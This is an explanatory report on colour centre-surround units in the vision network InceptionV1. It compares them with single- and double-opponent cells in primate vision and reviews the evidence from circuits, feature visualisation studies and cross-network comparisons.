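# Colour centre-surround units in InceptionV1 and their likeness to biological vision

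## Centre-surround receptive fields and colour opponency

InceptionV1 is an artificial neural network that sorts photographs into categories such as breeds of dog. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata, Schubert and colleagues, 2020) groups the 1,056 units in the network's first five layers into families of similar detectors. The units in one family, called colour centre-surround units, respond to one colour in the middle of a small patch of the image and a roughly opposite colour around it.

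The term "centre-surround" comes from neuroscience, where physiologists have mapped centres and surrounds in the eye since the 1950s. How well it fits the units in InceptionV1 depends on a distinction between two kinds of colour-sensitive cell that look alike in diagrams but behave quite differently.

### Receptive fields with two parts

A cell in the visual system responds to light from only a small part of the scene. The physiologist Keffer Hartline, who recorded from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve in the 1930s, defined a cell's receptive field as the area of the retina that light must strike to make the cell fire. Kuffler (1953), in *Discharge Patterns and Functional Organization of Mammalian Retina*, widened the definition to include any area that excites or inhibits the cell, even one that cannot make it fire on its own.

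Kuffler needed the wider definition because of what he saw in cats. He recorded from single retinal ganglion cells, the neurons whose fibres form the optic nerve, while shining a spot of light 0.2 mm wide on different parts of the retina. One cell fired when the light came on near the electrode, only when it went off half a millimetre away, and at both times at a point in between. Other cells had the reverse layout, with "off" responses in the middle and "on" responses around them. In Hartline's frogs, a cell had given the same response to light anywhere in its field, so a field with two opposed regions was new.

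A centre-surround receptive field has a middle region and an outer ring with opposite effects on the response, so more light can produce less firing. Lecture slides from Princeton University illustrate this with a weight of +5 for the centre and −4 for the surround. Light of strength 1 on the centre alone gives 5 spikes, while the same light over the whole field gives 5 − 4 = 1. Horace Barlow reported the concentric layout in the frog in 1953, as Enroth-Cugell and Robson (1966) note in their work on ganglion cells.

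Real receptive fields are less regular than the two circles usually drawn. Some that Kuffler mapped were irregular, with gaps between the responsive areas. Brighter background light also shrank the fields and weakened the surround before the centre, until some cells gave only the centre's type of response to small spots. A receptive field map therefore describes the field under the lighting and stimuli used to make it.

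### From the cones to the cortex

Kuffler worked with white light. Colour vision starts in the cones, the retina's daylight receptors. Humans and many other primates have three types, called L, M and S for long, middle and short wavelengths (loosely, red, green and blue). A single cone can't signal colour, because its output depends only on how many photons it absorbs. *Reconciling Color Vision Models With Midget Ganglion Cell Receptive Fields* (Patterson, Neitz and Neitz, 2019) gives the example of an M cone, which responds identically to blue light at 467 nanometres and yellow light at 582 nanometres. A brighter light at a wavelength the cone absorbs poorly can also produce the same response as a dimmer light at a wavelength it absorbs well. The visual system therefore has to compare the outputs of different cone types to recover wavelength.

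Near the centre of the retina, most ganglion cells are midget cells. A single L or M cone drives the centre of each midget cell's receptive field, and neighbouring cones supply the surround. Ganglion cells send their signals to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the thalamus, which sends signals on to the primary visual cortex (V1). Gegenfurtner and Kiper's *Color Vision* describes three separate colour-opponent channels along this route.

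Some colours excite a colour-opponent cell and others inhibit it. Russell De Valois and his collaborators found such cells in the LGN of macaque monkeys in 1958. De Valois, Abramov and Jacobs published a fuller account in 1966, which Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020) summarise in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*. De Valois and his colleagues tested cells with light of one wavelength at a time. They found some that red excited and green inhibited, some that blue excited and yellow inhibited, and the reverse of each. Other LGN cells responded in the same direction across a broad range of wavelengths. Later work tied the red-green and blue-yellow axes to cone signals rather than to pure hues.

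De Valois used diffuse light, which cannot show where in the field each colour acts. In *Spatial and Chromatic Interactions in the Lateral Geniculate Body*, Wiesel and Hubel (1966) studied this in 16 anaesthetised rhesus monkeys. They tested each cell with a spot that just filled the field's centre and another that covered the whole field, using both white light and single wavelengths. They judged the weakest effective light by listening for a change in the cell's firing. Repeated measurements usually agreed to within 0.1 to 0.2 log units, and the differences Wiesel and Hubel reported were far larger.

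One cell with this pattern fired vigorously in response to a small red spot and equally vigorously to a large one, so red light in the surround made no difference. A small blue spot had no consistent effect, but a large one silenced the cell, which then fired a burst when the light went off. A small white spot excited the cell, while a large one had no effect. The simplest wiring that fits these responses is that red-sensitive cones excite the cell from a centre half a degree across, and green-sensitive cones inhibit it from a surround that extends to about six degrees. Green-sensitive cones also absorb some blue light, which is why the large blue spot inhibited the cell.

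Wiesel and Hubel recorded 213 cells in the LGN's four upper layers and sorted them into three types:

- **Type I** (164 cells) had a centre and a surround with different colour sensitivities. The red-centre cell above belongs here, and 75 of the 213 cells shared its exact layout. Only three type I cells had a clear input from blue-sensitive cones.
- **Type II** (15 cells, seven of them provisionally) had opposed colour inputs spread over the same area, with no surround. One of these cells fired to yellow and fell silent to blue anywhere in its field, and white light of any size left it unmoved.
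- **Type III** (34 cells) had a centre and a surround with the same colour sensitivity, much like Kuffler's cells in the cat.

### Single-opponent and double-opponent cells

The type I cell compares red in one place with green in another, but it does not compare the colours of the two places. A single-opponent cell compares two cone types without comparing colour between places. A double-opponent cell is colour-opponent in each part of its field, with the sign reversed between the parts. For example, red might excite it and green inhibit it in the centre, while green excites it and red inhibits it in the surround.

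A toy calculation with no measured quantities shows the difference. Let R and G be the amounts of red and green light, each either 0 or 1, and let c and s stand for centre and surround. White light counts as both red and green, and black as neither.

- Single-opponent response: max(0, Rc − Gs)
- Double-opponent response: max(0, (Rc − Gc) − (Rs − Gs))

Taking the maximum with 0 turns any negative total into zero, since no cell can fire a negative number of spikes.

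| Stimulus | Rc | Gc | Rs | Gs | Single-opponent | Double-opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red spot on green | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Uniform white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| White spot on black | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Uniform red excites the toy single-opponent cell because the surround contains no green to oppose the red in the centre. In the double-opponent cell, red in the surround cancels red in the centre. A red spot with a green ring around it shuts off the single-opponent cell and gives the double-opponent cell its largest response.

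Of these opponent cells, only the double-opponent cell responds more to a red spot on green than to uniform red, so a preference for red surrounded by green identifies that type. Wiesel and Hubel's label for the most common type I cell, "red-on center, green off-surround", can be misread as describing the same preference. "Off" means that green in the surround inhibits the cell, so a green ring is about the least effective surround for its red spot. A type II cell is unaffected by the ring. Its toy formula, max(0, Rc − Gc), gives 1 for both uniform red and a red spot on green.

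The single-opponent formula predicts the real cell's responses fairly well. It is correct for the large red spot and for both sizes of white spot. It is less accurate for large blue or green spots, for which it returns zero, while the real cell had a background firing rate and visibly stopped firing. Clipping the output at zero hides this inhibition, as it does in artificial networks.

The double-opponent column also has a biological counterpart. The review *Beyond Rehabilitation of Acuity, Ocular Alignment, and Binocularity in Infantile Strabismus* describes concentric double-opponent cells in V1 that respond poorly or not at all to white light in any form, and to diffuse light of any wavelength. It gives their share as 5 to 10 per cent of V1 neurons. *A computational theory of visual receptive fields* reaches the same arrangement mathematically by taking the difference between red and green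 at every point and applying the Laplacian of a Gaussian, a standard centre-surround filter, which gives a smooth version of the toy formula.

Double-opponent cells may help colours look stable as the light changes. Suppose the light over a scene turns redder. In the toy model, the single-opponent response to a given surface can rise because Rc has risen. If Rc and Rs rise by the same amount, the double-opponent response does not change. Real illumination multiplies the light from each surface instead of adding a fixed amount, so the cancellation is only approximate in practice, but Patterson and colleagues make the same basic argument for colour stability.

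Double-opponent cells respond weakly to broad areas of colour. In *Cortical double-opponent cells and human color perception*, Shapley, Nunez and Gordon (2019) contrast single-opponent V1 cells, which are suited to large uniform regions, with double-opponent ones, which respond best to patterns of about two cycles per degree of visual angle. They had nine people rate how saturated a red-grey checkerboard and a uniform red square looked. As colour contrast rose, the checkerboard's ratings climbed much more steeply, even after correcting for the half of it that was grey. Shapley and colleagues attribute the difference to double-opponent cells, but this is a hypothesis because the experiment didn't record from any cells.

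They also describe double-opponent cells as tuned to orientation, whereas a field of concentric rings is not. De and Horwitz (2022), in *Coding of chromatic spatial contrast by macaque V1 neurons*, studied double-opponent cells by stimulating two neighbouring parts of each cell's receptive field. Across 25 such cells, the colours that tended to precede a spike when shown in one part were nearly opposite to those in the other, with an average correlation of −0.76. The concentric layout is thus one of several forms of double opponency.

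The literature uses "single-opponent" and "double-opponent" inconsistently. Harris and colleagues call a cell double-opponent if it is both spatially opponent and colour-opponent, a definition that includes Wiesel and Hubel's red-centre cell. They therefore describe double opponency in the retina. De and Horwitz say that double-opponent cells first appear in V1 in the primate visual system, but this disagreement is mostly about what the word means. Patterson and colleagues use "single-opponent" only for type II fields. This report uses "double-opponent" strictly, for receptive fields in which the colour preference reverses sign from one part to another, and "single-opponent" for both type I and type II fields.

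### Convolutional layers and feature visualisation

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network that takes in a colour image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Each convolutional layer turns the grids it receives into new ones. Each new grid is a channel, also called a "unit" or "neuron" here. To compute a channel, the layer slides a small window across its input. At every position, it multiplies the numbers inside the window by a fixed set of weights, then adds up the products and a constant. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces any negative total with zero, as max(0, …) does in the toy formulas. Because the weights are the same at every position, the unit detects the same pattern wherever it occurs.

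Positive weights excite a unit and negative weights inhibit it, so the toy double-opponent cell can be written as a unit with weights of +1 for red and −1 for green in the centre, and the opposite signs in the surround. A unit with a 1×1 window sees only one position, so it can subtract green from red but cannot compare the centre with the surround unless earlier layers have already done so. A unit with a 3×3 window can make that comparison directly. Receptive fields also grow with depth, because each position in a later layer takes input from a patch of the layer before.

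Training sets these weights by adjusting them to make the network better at classifying images. *Curve Detectors*, a companion article on another family of InceptionV1 units, points out that nothing in this process explicitly rewards meaningful units. Researchers have to work out afterwards what each unit detects.

Feature visualisation is one tool for this. It starts from a random image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase a chosen unit's activation. It would produce a red spot on green for the toy double-opponent unit, and a red centre in a surround without green for the toy single-opponent unit.

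An optimised image shows what excites a unit, but finding out what inhibits it takes the weights or further tests with white and uniform colour. For example, a unit that adds red in the centre to green in the surround, max(0, Rc + Gs), responds to a red spot on green with 2, the same as the double-opponent unit, and its optimised image could well have a reddish middle and a greenish ring. But it also responds to uniform white with 2 and to uniform red with 1, so it is not opponent. Olah and colleagues make modest claims for these images, comparing them to variable names in a program, and they also used each unit's connections to neighbouring layers and photographs that activate it.

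### The first five layers of InceptionV1

The image passes through conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b, in that order. Most units in conv2d0 detect either colour contrast or edges, and the edge detectors use striped patterns known as Gabor filters. The next layer, conv2d1, is a 1×1 convolution, and many of its units respond to an edge regardless of its exact position or which side is darker.

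Colour centre-surround units first appear in conv2d2, a 3×3 convolution that also contains the first detectors for lines, corners and tiny curves. Mixed3a adds detectors for more developed curves, small circles and the absence of colour. In mixed3b, some units respond to object boundaries or crude heads, but the layer still has colour centre-surround units, which Olah and colleagues cite as an example of its many low-level features.

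## What the InceptionV1 units detect and how they are built

### Sorting the units by hand

The catalogue of InceptionV1's early layers grew out of Chris Olah's attempt to think at least briefly about every unit in the network. Olah and colleagues sorted the units by their feature visualisations, the photographs that activate them (dataset examples), and their incoming and outgoing weights.

"An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" describes its families of units as "ad-hoc, human defined collections". It suggests that some are real groupings, while others are categories of convenience or ones in which confidence is low. Some units were the subject of whole articles, while many others were studied for only a few minutes. The series has articles on curve detectors and on high-low frequency detectors (which respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other), but none on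 colour centre-surround units.

Automated sorting can mislabel units. Net Dissect, which labels each unit with the concept that best matches its activity, matched one mixed3b unit to a cat, although the unit appears to detect whiskers pointing left. People who sort units by hand may instead see the patterns they expect. The online catalogue therefore lets readers inspect any unit's weights to the 50 units it connects to most strongly in each neighbouring layer, whether or not those weights fit the unit's description.

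### The family from layer to layer

The network compares colours in layers that come before its centre-surround units. Many units in conv2d0 are colour contrast units, which respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. They are messier than their counterparts in other networks, probably because little of the training signal reached the first layers of this early design. Conv2d1 contains colour contrast units that tolerate more variation in the input. Colour centre-surround units follow in conv2d2, where colour and texture detectors start to make up a large share of units.

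The family continues through mixed3a and mixed3b. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports such units up to the seventh or even eighth layer, which are mixed4b and mixed4c if each mixed block counts as one layer. There, these simple colour detectors occur alongside units for whole objects. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows units for trees and billiard balls in mixed4b, and for palm trees and wheels in mixed4c.

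Within a layer, members of the family differ mainly in hue. Olah and colleagues call this hue equivariance, borrowing a term from group theory. A function f is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x). Here x is an image, f(x) is the list of the units' responses, and g shifts every hue in the image by the same angle around the colour wheel and reorders the list to match. For example, a shift of 60 degrees turns a red spot on cyan into a yellow spot on blue, so the activity should move from the red-centre unit to the yellow-centre unit.

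The equation holds only roughly in a real network. Some equivariant families are missing members, and some units respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red.

### Similar units in other families

Colour contrast units vary in both orientation and hue. Shifting a unit's hues by 180 degrees swaps the colours on its two sides, which has the same effect as rotating the unit by half a turn. Rotating a centre-surround unit does not swap its colours, so the network needs separate units to detect a green spot on purple and a purple spot on green.

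Black-and-white versus colour units respond to grey on one side and colour on the other. They appear in mixed3a, where many colour detectors start to compare a colour with the absence of colour instead of with its opposite. Like the other mixed layers, mixed3a consists of parallel branches that do not exchange information within the layer. Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, found all nine of the layer's black-and-white versus colour units in a single branch that holds only 32 of its 256 units. If features fell into branches at random, the chance of this would be less than one in a hundred million. The branch's 5×5 window, the largest in the layer, is a poor explanation on its own for this clustering, because the 5×5 branch of mixed3b specialises in curves and boundaries instead of colour.

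Centre-surround units can also compare things other than colour. Unit 276 of mixed3b, for example, detects one texture in the middle and another around it. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), it draws on high-low frequency detectors and on earlier centre-surround and texture units. The family discussed here includes only the colour versions.

### How contrast units make a centre and a surround

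Olah and colleagues show several green-purple contrast units feeding two centre-surround units, one with a green centre and purple surround and the other with the reverse.

Some contrast units respond to green on their left and purple on their right. When one of these units fires just to the right of the centre, the green is on the side nearer the centre. That is evidence for a green spot on purple, so a green-centre unit should have a positive weight there. When the same contrast unit fires just to the left of the centre, the purple is nearer the centre, so the weight should be negative. Contrast units at other orientations have the same pattern of weights, rotated to match. Reversing all the signs gives the purple-centre unit.

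A toy version needs only five positions: a centre and its neighbours above, below, left and right. Let green count as +1, purple as −1 and grey as 0. Four contrast detectors, one for each neighbour, compute

max(0, centre − neighbour)

and the centre-surround unit adds up the four results.

| Stimulus | Centre | Neighbours | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green spot on purple | +1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 8 |
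| Green with one purple neighbour | +1 | −1, +1, +1, +1 | 2 |
| Uniform green | +1 | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 0 |
| Uniform purple | −1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| Purple spot on green | −1 | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 0 |
| Grey spot on purple | 0 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 4 |
| Grey spot, half green and half purple around it | 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 2 |

Assuming the contrast detectors ignore uniform colour, the centre-surround unit gives zero response to it, as a double-opponent cell does. If the real detectors respond to uniform colour even slightly, the centre-surround unit could too.

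A grey spot on purple produces half the toy unit's maximum response, although the spot contains no green. The unit measures how much greener the centre is than its neighbours, so "green-centre unit" is a slightly misleading name.

The response in the last row looks like a mistake, since the spot is exactly as green as the average of its surroundings. It occurs because each detector clips negative results to zero before the unit adds them. The unit could correct this by using negative weights to subtract the outputs of four reversed detectors, max(0, neighbour − centre). For any difference d, max(0, d) − max(0, −d) = d, so the total would become 4 × centre minus the sum of the neighbours. The last row would then give 0, and after a final ReLU every other row would stay the same.

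A 3×3 convolution could compute that total directly from units for plain green and plain purple, without any contrast units. But contrast units have other uses. For example, horizontal colour contrasts of every hue excite a horizontal line detector, while vertical ones inhibit it. The network may build contrast units once and reuse them, though this is speculation.

### Grey centres and matching hues

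Another circuit is built the same way but contrasts colour with black and white. It starts with two factors, each a weighted combination of several units, one responding to colour in general and the other to its absence. Placing these factors side by side produces the black-and-white versus colour units, in various orientations. Later weights arrange those units around a point to produce units that respond to a grey centre surrounded by colour, or a coloured centre surrounded by grey. These are borderline members of the colour centre-surround family, since only one of their two regions has a hue.

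The black-and-white detector in mixed3a detects the absence of colour. Almost all its large weights are negative and connect it to colour units, so any colour stops it from firing. Olah and colleagues summarise this as NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR …). Negative weights cannot make a unit fire, so the excitation has to come from the constant the layer adds or from smaller positive weights.

The remaining circuit connects colour centre-surround units in one layer to those in the next. Each unit excites the next layer's unit with the same hue and tends to inhibit units with other hues. In early layers it inhibits units with very different hues, but in later layers it inhibits those with similar hues, and the weights between very different hues are close to zero. Olah and colleagues explain that the network has already separated very different colours by then, so it only has to separate similar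 ones.

An invented example shows how this sharpens a unit's tuning. Suppose an earlier red-centre unit responds with 1 to a red spot and 0.5 to an orange spot, and an earlier orange-centre unit responds with 0.5 to red and 1 to orange. If the later red-centre unit takes the red unit's output minus half the orange unit's, it responds to red with 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and to orange with 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

Olah and colleagues say they chose the units in the hue-to-hue circuit because the circuit was straightforward, and that other units may have more complex weights. The diagram therefore shows that the pattern exists in the network, but not how common it is.

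The other problem is that the displayed weights can be misleading. Some branches of mixed3a and mixed3b pass their input through a bottleneck, a 1×1 convolution with few channels, before applying a 3×3 or 5×5 convolution. The diagrams multiply the two sets of weights together and ignore the ReLU between them. Suppose unit A has a weight of −1 to a bottleneck channel, which has a weight of −2 to unit B. The product is +2, so A appears to excite B. But if A is the only active input and the constant is zero, the channel's total is negative, the ReLU sets it to zero, and B receives nothing. The displayed weight is right only while other inputs keep the channel above zero.

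### Seven tests of a detector

What would it take to show that a unit really detects a green spot on purple? Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, list seven arguments for their claim that curve detectors detect curves, and note that none of the seven is specific to curves. Applied to colour centre-surround units, they leave several gaps:

| Test | Curve detectors | Colour centre-surround units |
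|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Curves every time, even when the optimisation rewards variety | One hue inside another |
| Dataset examples | More than 800 images with hand-made labels | Part of the general sorting, without figures |
| Synthetic stimuli | Drawn curves and angles | None |
| Joint tuning | As a photograph rotates, one unit stops firing and the next starts | None |
| Implementation | Weights that trace out the curve | The contrast and hue-to-hue circuits |
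| Use in later layers | Circles, spirals and 3D curvature | Same-hue units in the next layer |
| Handwritten circuit | Hand-set weights that approximate the originals | None |

The circuits are the best evidence for the colour family. They show a plausible way to compute the response, and the weights rotate with the contrast units, as expected. But most of the quantitative evidence of a unit's behaviour is missing.

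Nick Cammarata sorted images into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and opposing curves without seeing how strongly they activated one mixed3b curve detector. His labels matched the activations well, and strong activation reliably meant a curve. But the unit fired in only 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly. *Curve Detectors* reports that curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the unit's average output. Cammarata and his co-authors attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. Even a well-studied detector therefore appears less selective across its full range of activations than at its peak, and there is no comparable figure for colour centre-surround units.

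Joint tuning would test hue equivariance directly. A researcher could take photographs that activate the red-centre unit, shift their hues step by step, and check that the yellow-centre unit responds in its place. Olah and colleagues tested equivariance to rotation. They trained a network that forced half its units to come in 16 rotated copies, and it learned analogues of InceptionV1's curve, boundary, divot and fur detectors. This result confirmed a prediction about rotation, but the experiment did not impose hue symmetry.

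Synthetic stimuli could be even simpler: coloured discs inside coloured rings, with the two hues varied independently and with white and uniform fields included. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes a similar experiment on another family, using a grid of patterns that varied in orientation and in the ratio between the two frequencies. For colour, such a grid would distinguish units that need both the centre and the surround from those that respond mostly to the centre. The results might also be surprising, since barely visible changes to a drawn curve shifted the response by several standard deviations in the curve experiments, and edge detectors as early as conv2d1 are similarly fragile.

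### Can feature visualisations be trusted?

A unit with a colourful feature visualisation is not always a colour detector. Visualisations of curve detectors have bright, opposite hues on the two sides of the curve, although the units respond to curves of almost any colour. Visualisations of high-low frequency detectors show green and magenta on the fine-textured side. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* traces this to the high-frequency units that feed them, some of which seem to respond slightly to bright green and magenta. Optimisation adds anything that raises the activation, even slightly. Judging by the visualisation alone, the colours of a green-purple centre-surround unit could also come from a minor preference, but the contrast circuit makes this much less likely.

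Several groups have since tested feature visualisation more generally. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people images that strongly or weakly activate a unit of InceptionV1, and asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82 per cent of the time when the reference images were feature visualisations, and 92 per cent when they were ordinary photographs. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

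Photographs helped both experts and lay people more than visualisations did across most layers. People scored slightly higher on units that researchers had hand-picked as easy to interpret than on random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Borowski and colleagues also made the task about as easy as they could by taking the two new photographs from opposite extremes of the unit's activation range. When people saw a single reference image that activated the unit, accuracy fell to about 65 per cent for visualisations and 73 per cent for photographs. These results support Olah and colleagues' decision to use dataset examples as well as visualisations, but give little reason to rely on one optimised image.

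Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether feature visualisations help people identify what causes a unit to respond. They covered one of two square patches in a photograph and asked which change would affect the unit more. Neither crowd workers nor experts did substantially better with feature visualisations than with simpler alternatives such as photographs.

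Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) criticise feature visualisation more harshly in *Don't trust your eyes*. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that recognises when an input is a feature visualisation and switches to a different response. The visualisations of the last layer's units then showed arbitrary patterns, while the network's accuracy on photographs barely changed, from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. Nobody suspects that the original InceptionV1 contains such a circuit, so they also examined the unmodified network. They compared the activity produced by a class's visualisation with the activity produced by photographs of that class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the two differed about as much as the activity produced by photographs of unrelated classes.

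The visualisations in that test were for units in the last layer, such as the one for "cat". A synthetic cat can have strange colours and textures and still activate that unit, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that low-level differences of this kind are harmless. Their experiment does not show that an image optimised for a conv2d2 unit misrepresents that unit.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove more generally that knowing the inputs that produce a function's highest and lowest values is not enough to predict its other values, even if the function is a neural network or is convex. For example, the best image for the unit in the previous section that adds red in the centre to green in the surround looks opponent, but the unit also responds to white. Extra knowledge about the function can remove the ambiguity, and researchers have some for the early layers, because they can read the weights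 through only a few layers. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network and other methods to confirm what the visualisations suggest. For colour centre-surround units, researchers can start by reading the circuits, but they still need to measure responses to controlled colours.

A single unit may also be the wrong thing to study. *Zoom In* describes a later InceptionV1 unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and suggests that networks spread some features over several units to save space. Gorton (2024) studied the same five early layers with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Gorton's default settings allowed twice as many features as units in conv2d0, four times as many in conv2d1 and conv2d2, and eight times as many in mixed3a and mixed3b.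 If colour features also spread over several units, a catalogue of single units could miss some members of the family or combine members that should be separate.

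## Whether the same units form in other vision networks

A catalogue of one network's units is more useful if other networks contain the same ones. The universality hypothesis is that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks. Olah and colleagues suggest that researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of visual features for many networks if the hypothesis is true in a strong sense, but would have to study each network from scratch if it is mostly false.

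For the colour centre-surround family, the hypothesis amounts to three separate claims:

1. Other networks contain colour-sensitive units. A researcher can show this by comparing each unit's responses to colour photographs and to greyscale copies.
2. Other networks contain colour centre-surround units. This takes images in which the colours of the centre and surround vary independently, and a check that the layout is concentric rather than side by side.
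3. Other networks build these units with the same circuit. This takes finding both the centre-surround units and the contrast units that feed them, then showing that the weights between them follow the InceptionV1 pattern.

Several studies support the first claim. The evidence for the second is indirect, and no published study appears to test the third.

### The standard set by high-low frequency detectors

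*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* states that the families of units it describes recur across models. *Zoom In*, from the same year, is more cautious and calls the evidence for universality "anecdotal". Olah and colleagues had seen a couple of low-level features in AlexNet, InceptionV1, InceptionV3 and residual networks, and in models trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of the usual ImageNet. They illustrate only curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors.

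Chris Olah's rough note *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021) makes the stronger claim that the same features and circuits form "again and again across models", and reports that every vision network Olah had studied contained high-low frequency detectors. But Olah warns that the note is speculative, and it doesn't mention colour centre-surround units.

Earlier researchers had found units in different networks whose activity was highly correlated. Olah and colleagues point out that correlation is not enough to show that two units detect the same feature, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would fire on many of the same photographs. Likewise, a unit for plain red and a unit for red on cyan could both respond to a red buoy at sea.

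*High-Low Frequency Detectors* is the best example of how to compare units across networks properly. It shows individual units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 next to their closest InceptionV1 counterparts. All of them lie between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through their networks, measured as the layer's index divided by the number of layers. Each network has a family of these detectors that together cover every orientation. A version of AlexNet trained on scene photographs also has candidates for three orientations.

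The article then compares how the networks build these units, using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of weights with a few simple components. Each component has a list of input units and a map of where those units excite or inhibit the detector. In InceptionV1, one component collects the inputs that respond to fine texture and another collects those that respond to coarse texture, and their maps are nearly mirror images. The same two components appear in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. InceptionV1 passes the relevant connections through a bottleneck, which could have produced this pattern by itself, but *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports similar components in models without a bottleneck.

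No one appears to have published an equivalent comparison for colour centre-surround units. It would require a family of matching units in several networks, covering a range of hues, whose weights from contrast units change sign across the centre. The high-low frequency article gives tuning curves only for InceptionV1, but a colour study would need tuning curves measured with controlled colours in every network, because optimised images can contain colours that barely affect a unit.

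One-to-one matching could also fail if a network detects the same feature but splits it among more specialised units. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* reports that some of the largest networks seem to split high-low frequency detectors into finer types. One of them, which Olah thinks was InceptionV3, has separate detectors for high against medium frequencies and for medium against low. A large network might likewise replace one red-centre unit with several that each require a particular surround. Whether that would count for or against universality depends on how strictly one reads "similar".

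### How many units are sensitive to colour?

*Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2017 paper by Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk, was one of the first studies to focus on colour in these networks. They examined AlexNet and VGG-19, a 19-layer network, using about 3,000 images from one collection and 15,000 from another. For each unit, they subtracted its average activation on greyscale versions of the images from its average on the colour versions. They counted a unit as colour-sensitive if the absolute difference was more than twice the standard deviation for its layer. By this test, about 7.1 per cent of the units in each layer of VGG-19 were colour-sensitive, with small variations.

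The steady percentage is little guide to how colour sensitivity changes with depth, because the threshold changes from layer to layer. If the differences in a layer followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 4.6 per cent of units would pass the threshold, however strong their colour responses were. For any distribution centred on zero, at most a quarter of units could pass. The average size of the difference is more informative, and Engilberge and colleagues found that it fell in deeper layers. Averaging over images can also hide opponent units. If colour raised a unit's activation in half the photographs and lowered it equally in the rest, the unit would score zero.

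Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, found far more colour units with a different method. They studied VGG-M, which has five convolutional layers. For each unit, they averaged the image patches that activated it most (up to 100), giving more weight to stronger activations. They then found the direction along which the colours in this average image varied most, and measured its angle from the black-to-white axis. Dividing the angle by 90 degrees gives an index from 0, for a pattern in shades of grey, to 1, for a pattern that varies only in colour.

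By this index, 40 per cent of units in the first layer were colour-selective, 30 per cent in the second and around 20 per cent in deeper layers. Rafegas and colleagues found similar results for two related networks, VGG-F and VGG-S. When they removed the colour from the images, the share that VGG-M misclassified rose from 27.5 to 51.1 per cent.

The gap between 7 and 40 per cent comes at least partly from the different definitions. Flachot (2022) suggests in *On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks* that it also arises because Engilberge and colleagues tested their networks on classes such as planes and sheep, for which colour is a poor clue. Despite the gap, colour-sensitive units are common in networks other than InceptionV1, which is enough to support the first claim.

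Neither measure identifies centre-surround units. The index of Rafegas and colleagues depends on which colours the average image contains, not where they appear. A red spot on a cyan background would score the same as a red half beside a cyan half if both images contained the same amount of each colour.

Engilberge and colleagues tested hue preferences with 100 images, each a single colour, so no surround contrasted with the centre. Some colour-sensitive units did not respond to any of these images. The researchers suggest that these units needed shapes or texture. A unit that responds only to differences in colour would also fail to respond, so this group could include colour centre-surround units, but it could also include many others.

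### Units that prefer two opposite hues

Rafegas and Vanrell (2017) reported in *Color Representation in CNNs* that the early layers of a trained network represent colour along a few opponent axes, while later layers have units for single hues and for combinations of colour and shape. In 2018 they analysed units that prefer two hues, and called a unit double-opponent if the patches that excited it most contained two distinct, roughly opposite colours. According to Harris and colleagues, the typical pairs were red and cyan, blue and yellow, and magenta and green.

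These pairs look like the colours of a centre-surround unit, but Harris and colleagues object that a preference for two hues does not show opponency. A unit that adds up the red and cyan light in its receptive field would prefer both hues without being inhibited by either.

Flachot found some units that responded most to one hue in a particular part of the image and had a second preferred hue there, usually about 180 degrees away on the colour wheel. These units could be mistaken for opponent units if judged only by the colours they prefer.

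Measuring inhibition does not settle the matter if the test images are unsuitable. Harris and colleagues, who mainly studied the effects of a bottleneck, tested colour with uniform fields of each hue and spatial layout with greyscale stripes. They called a unit double-opponent if some images in each set raised its response above its response to black and others lowered it. Two toy formulas from earlier in this report show the problem, if each unit has a small positive constant so that inhibition is visible:

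- The single-opponent unit, Rc − Gs, passes both tests. Uniform red excites it and uniform green inhibits it, while a bright centre excites it and a bright surround inhibits it.
- The double-opponent unit, (Rc − Gc) − (Rs − Gs), fails both. Its two halves cancel for every uniform colour, and red and green cancel for every pattern in shades of grey.

Real units are rarely this well balanced, so some double-opponent units would still pass the test. But the number that pass does not measure how many colour centre-surround units there are.

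The closest independent evidence comes from *Color for object recognition* (Flachot and Gegenfurtner, 2021), which covered AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. For each unit, the researchers found the image patch that activated it most across 1.2 million training images, divided the patch into segments by colour, and changed the hue of one segment at a time. They left the pattern of light and dark intact, so the patch kept the shape that the unit responds to most strongly.

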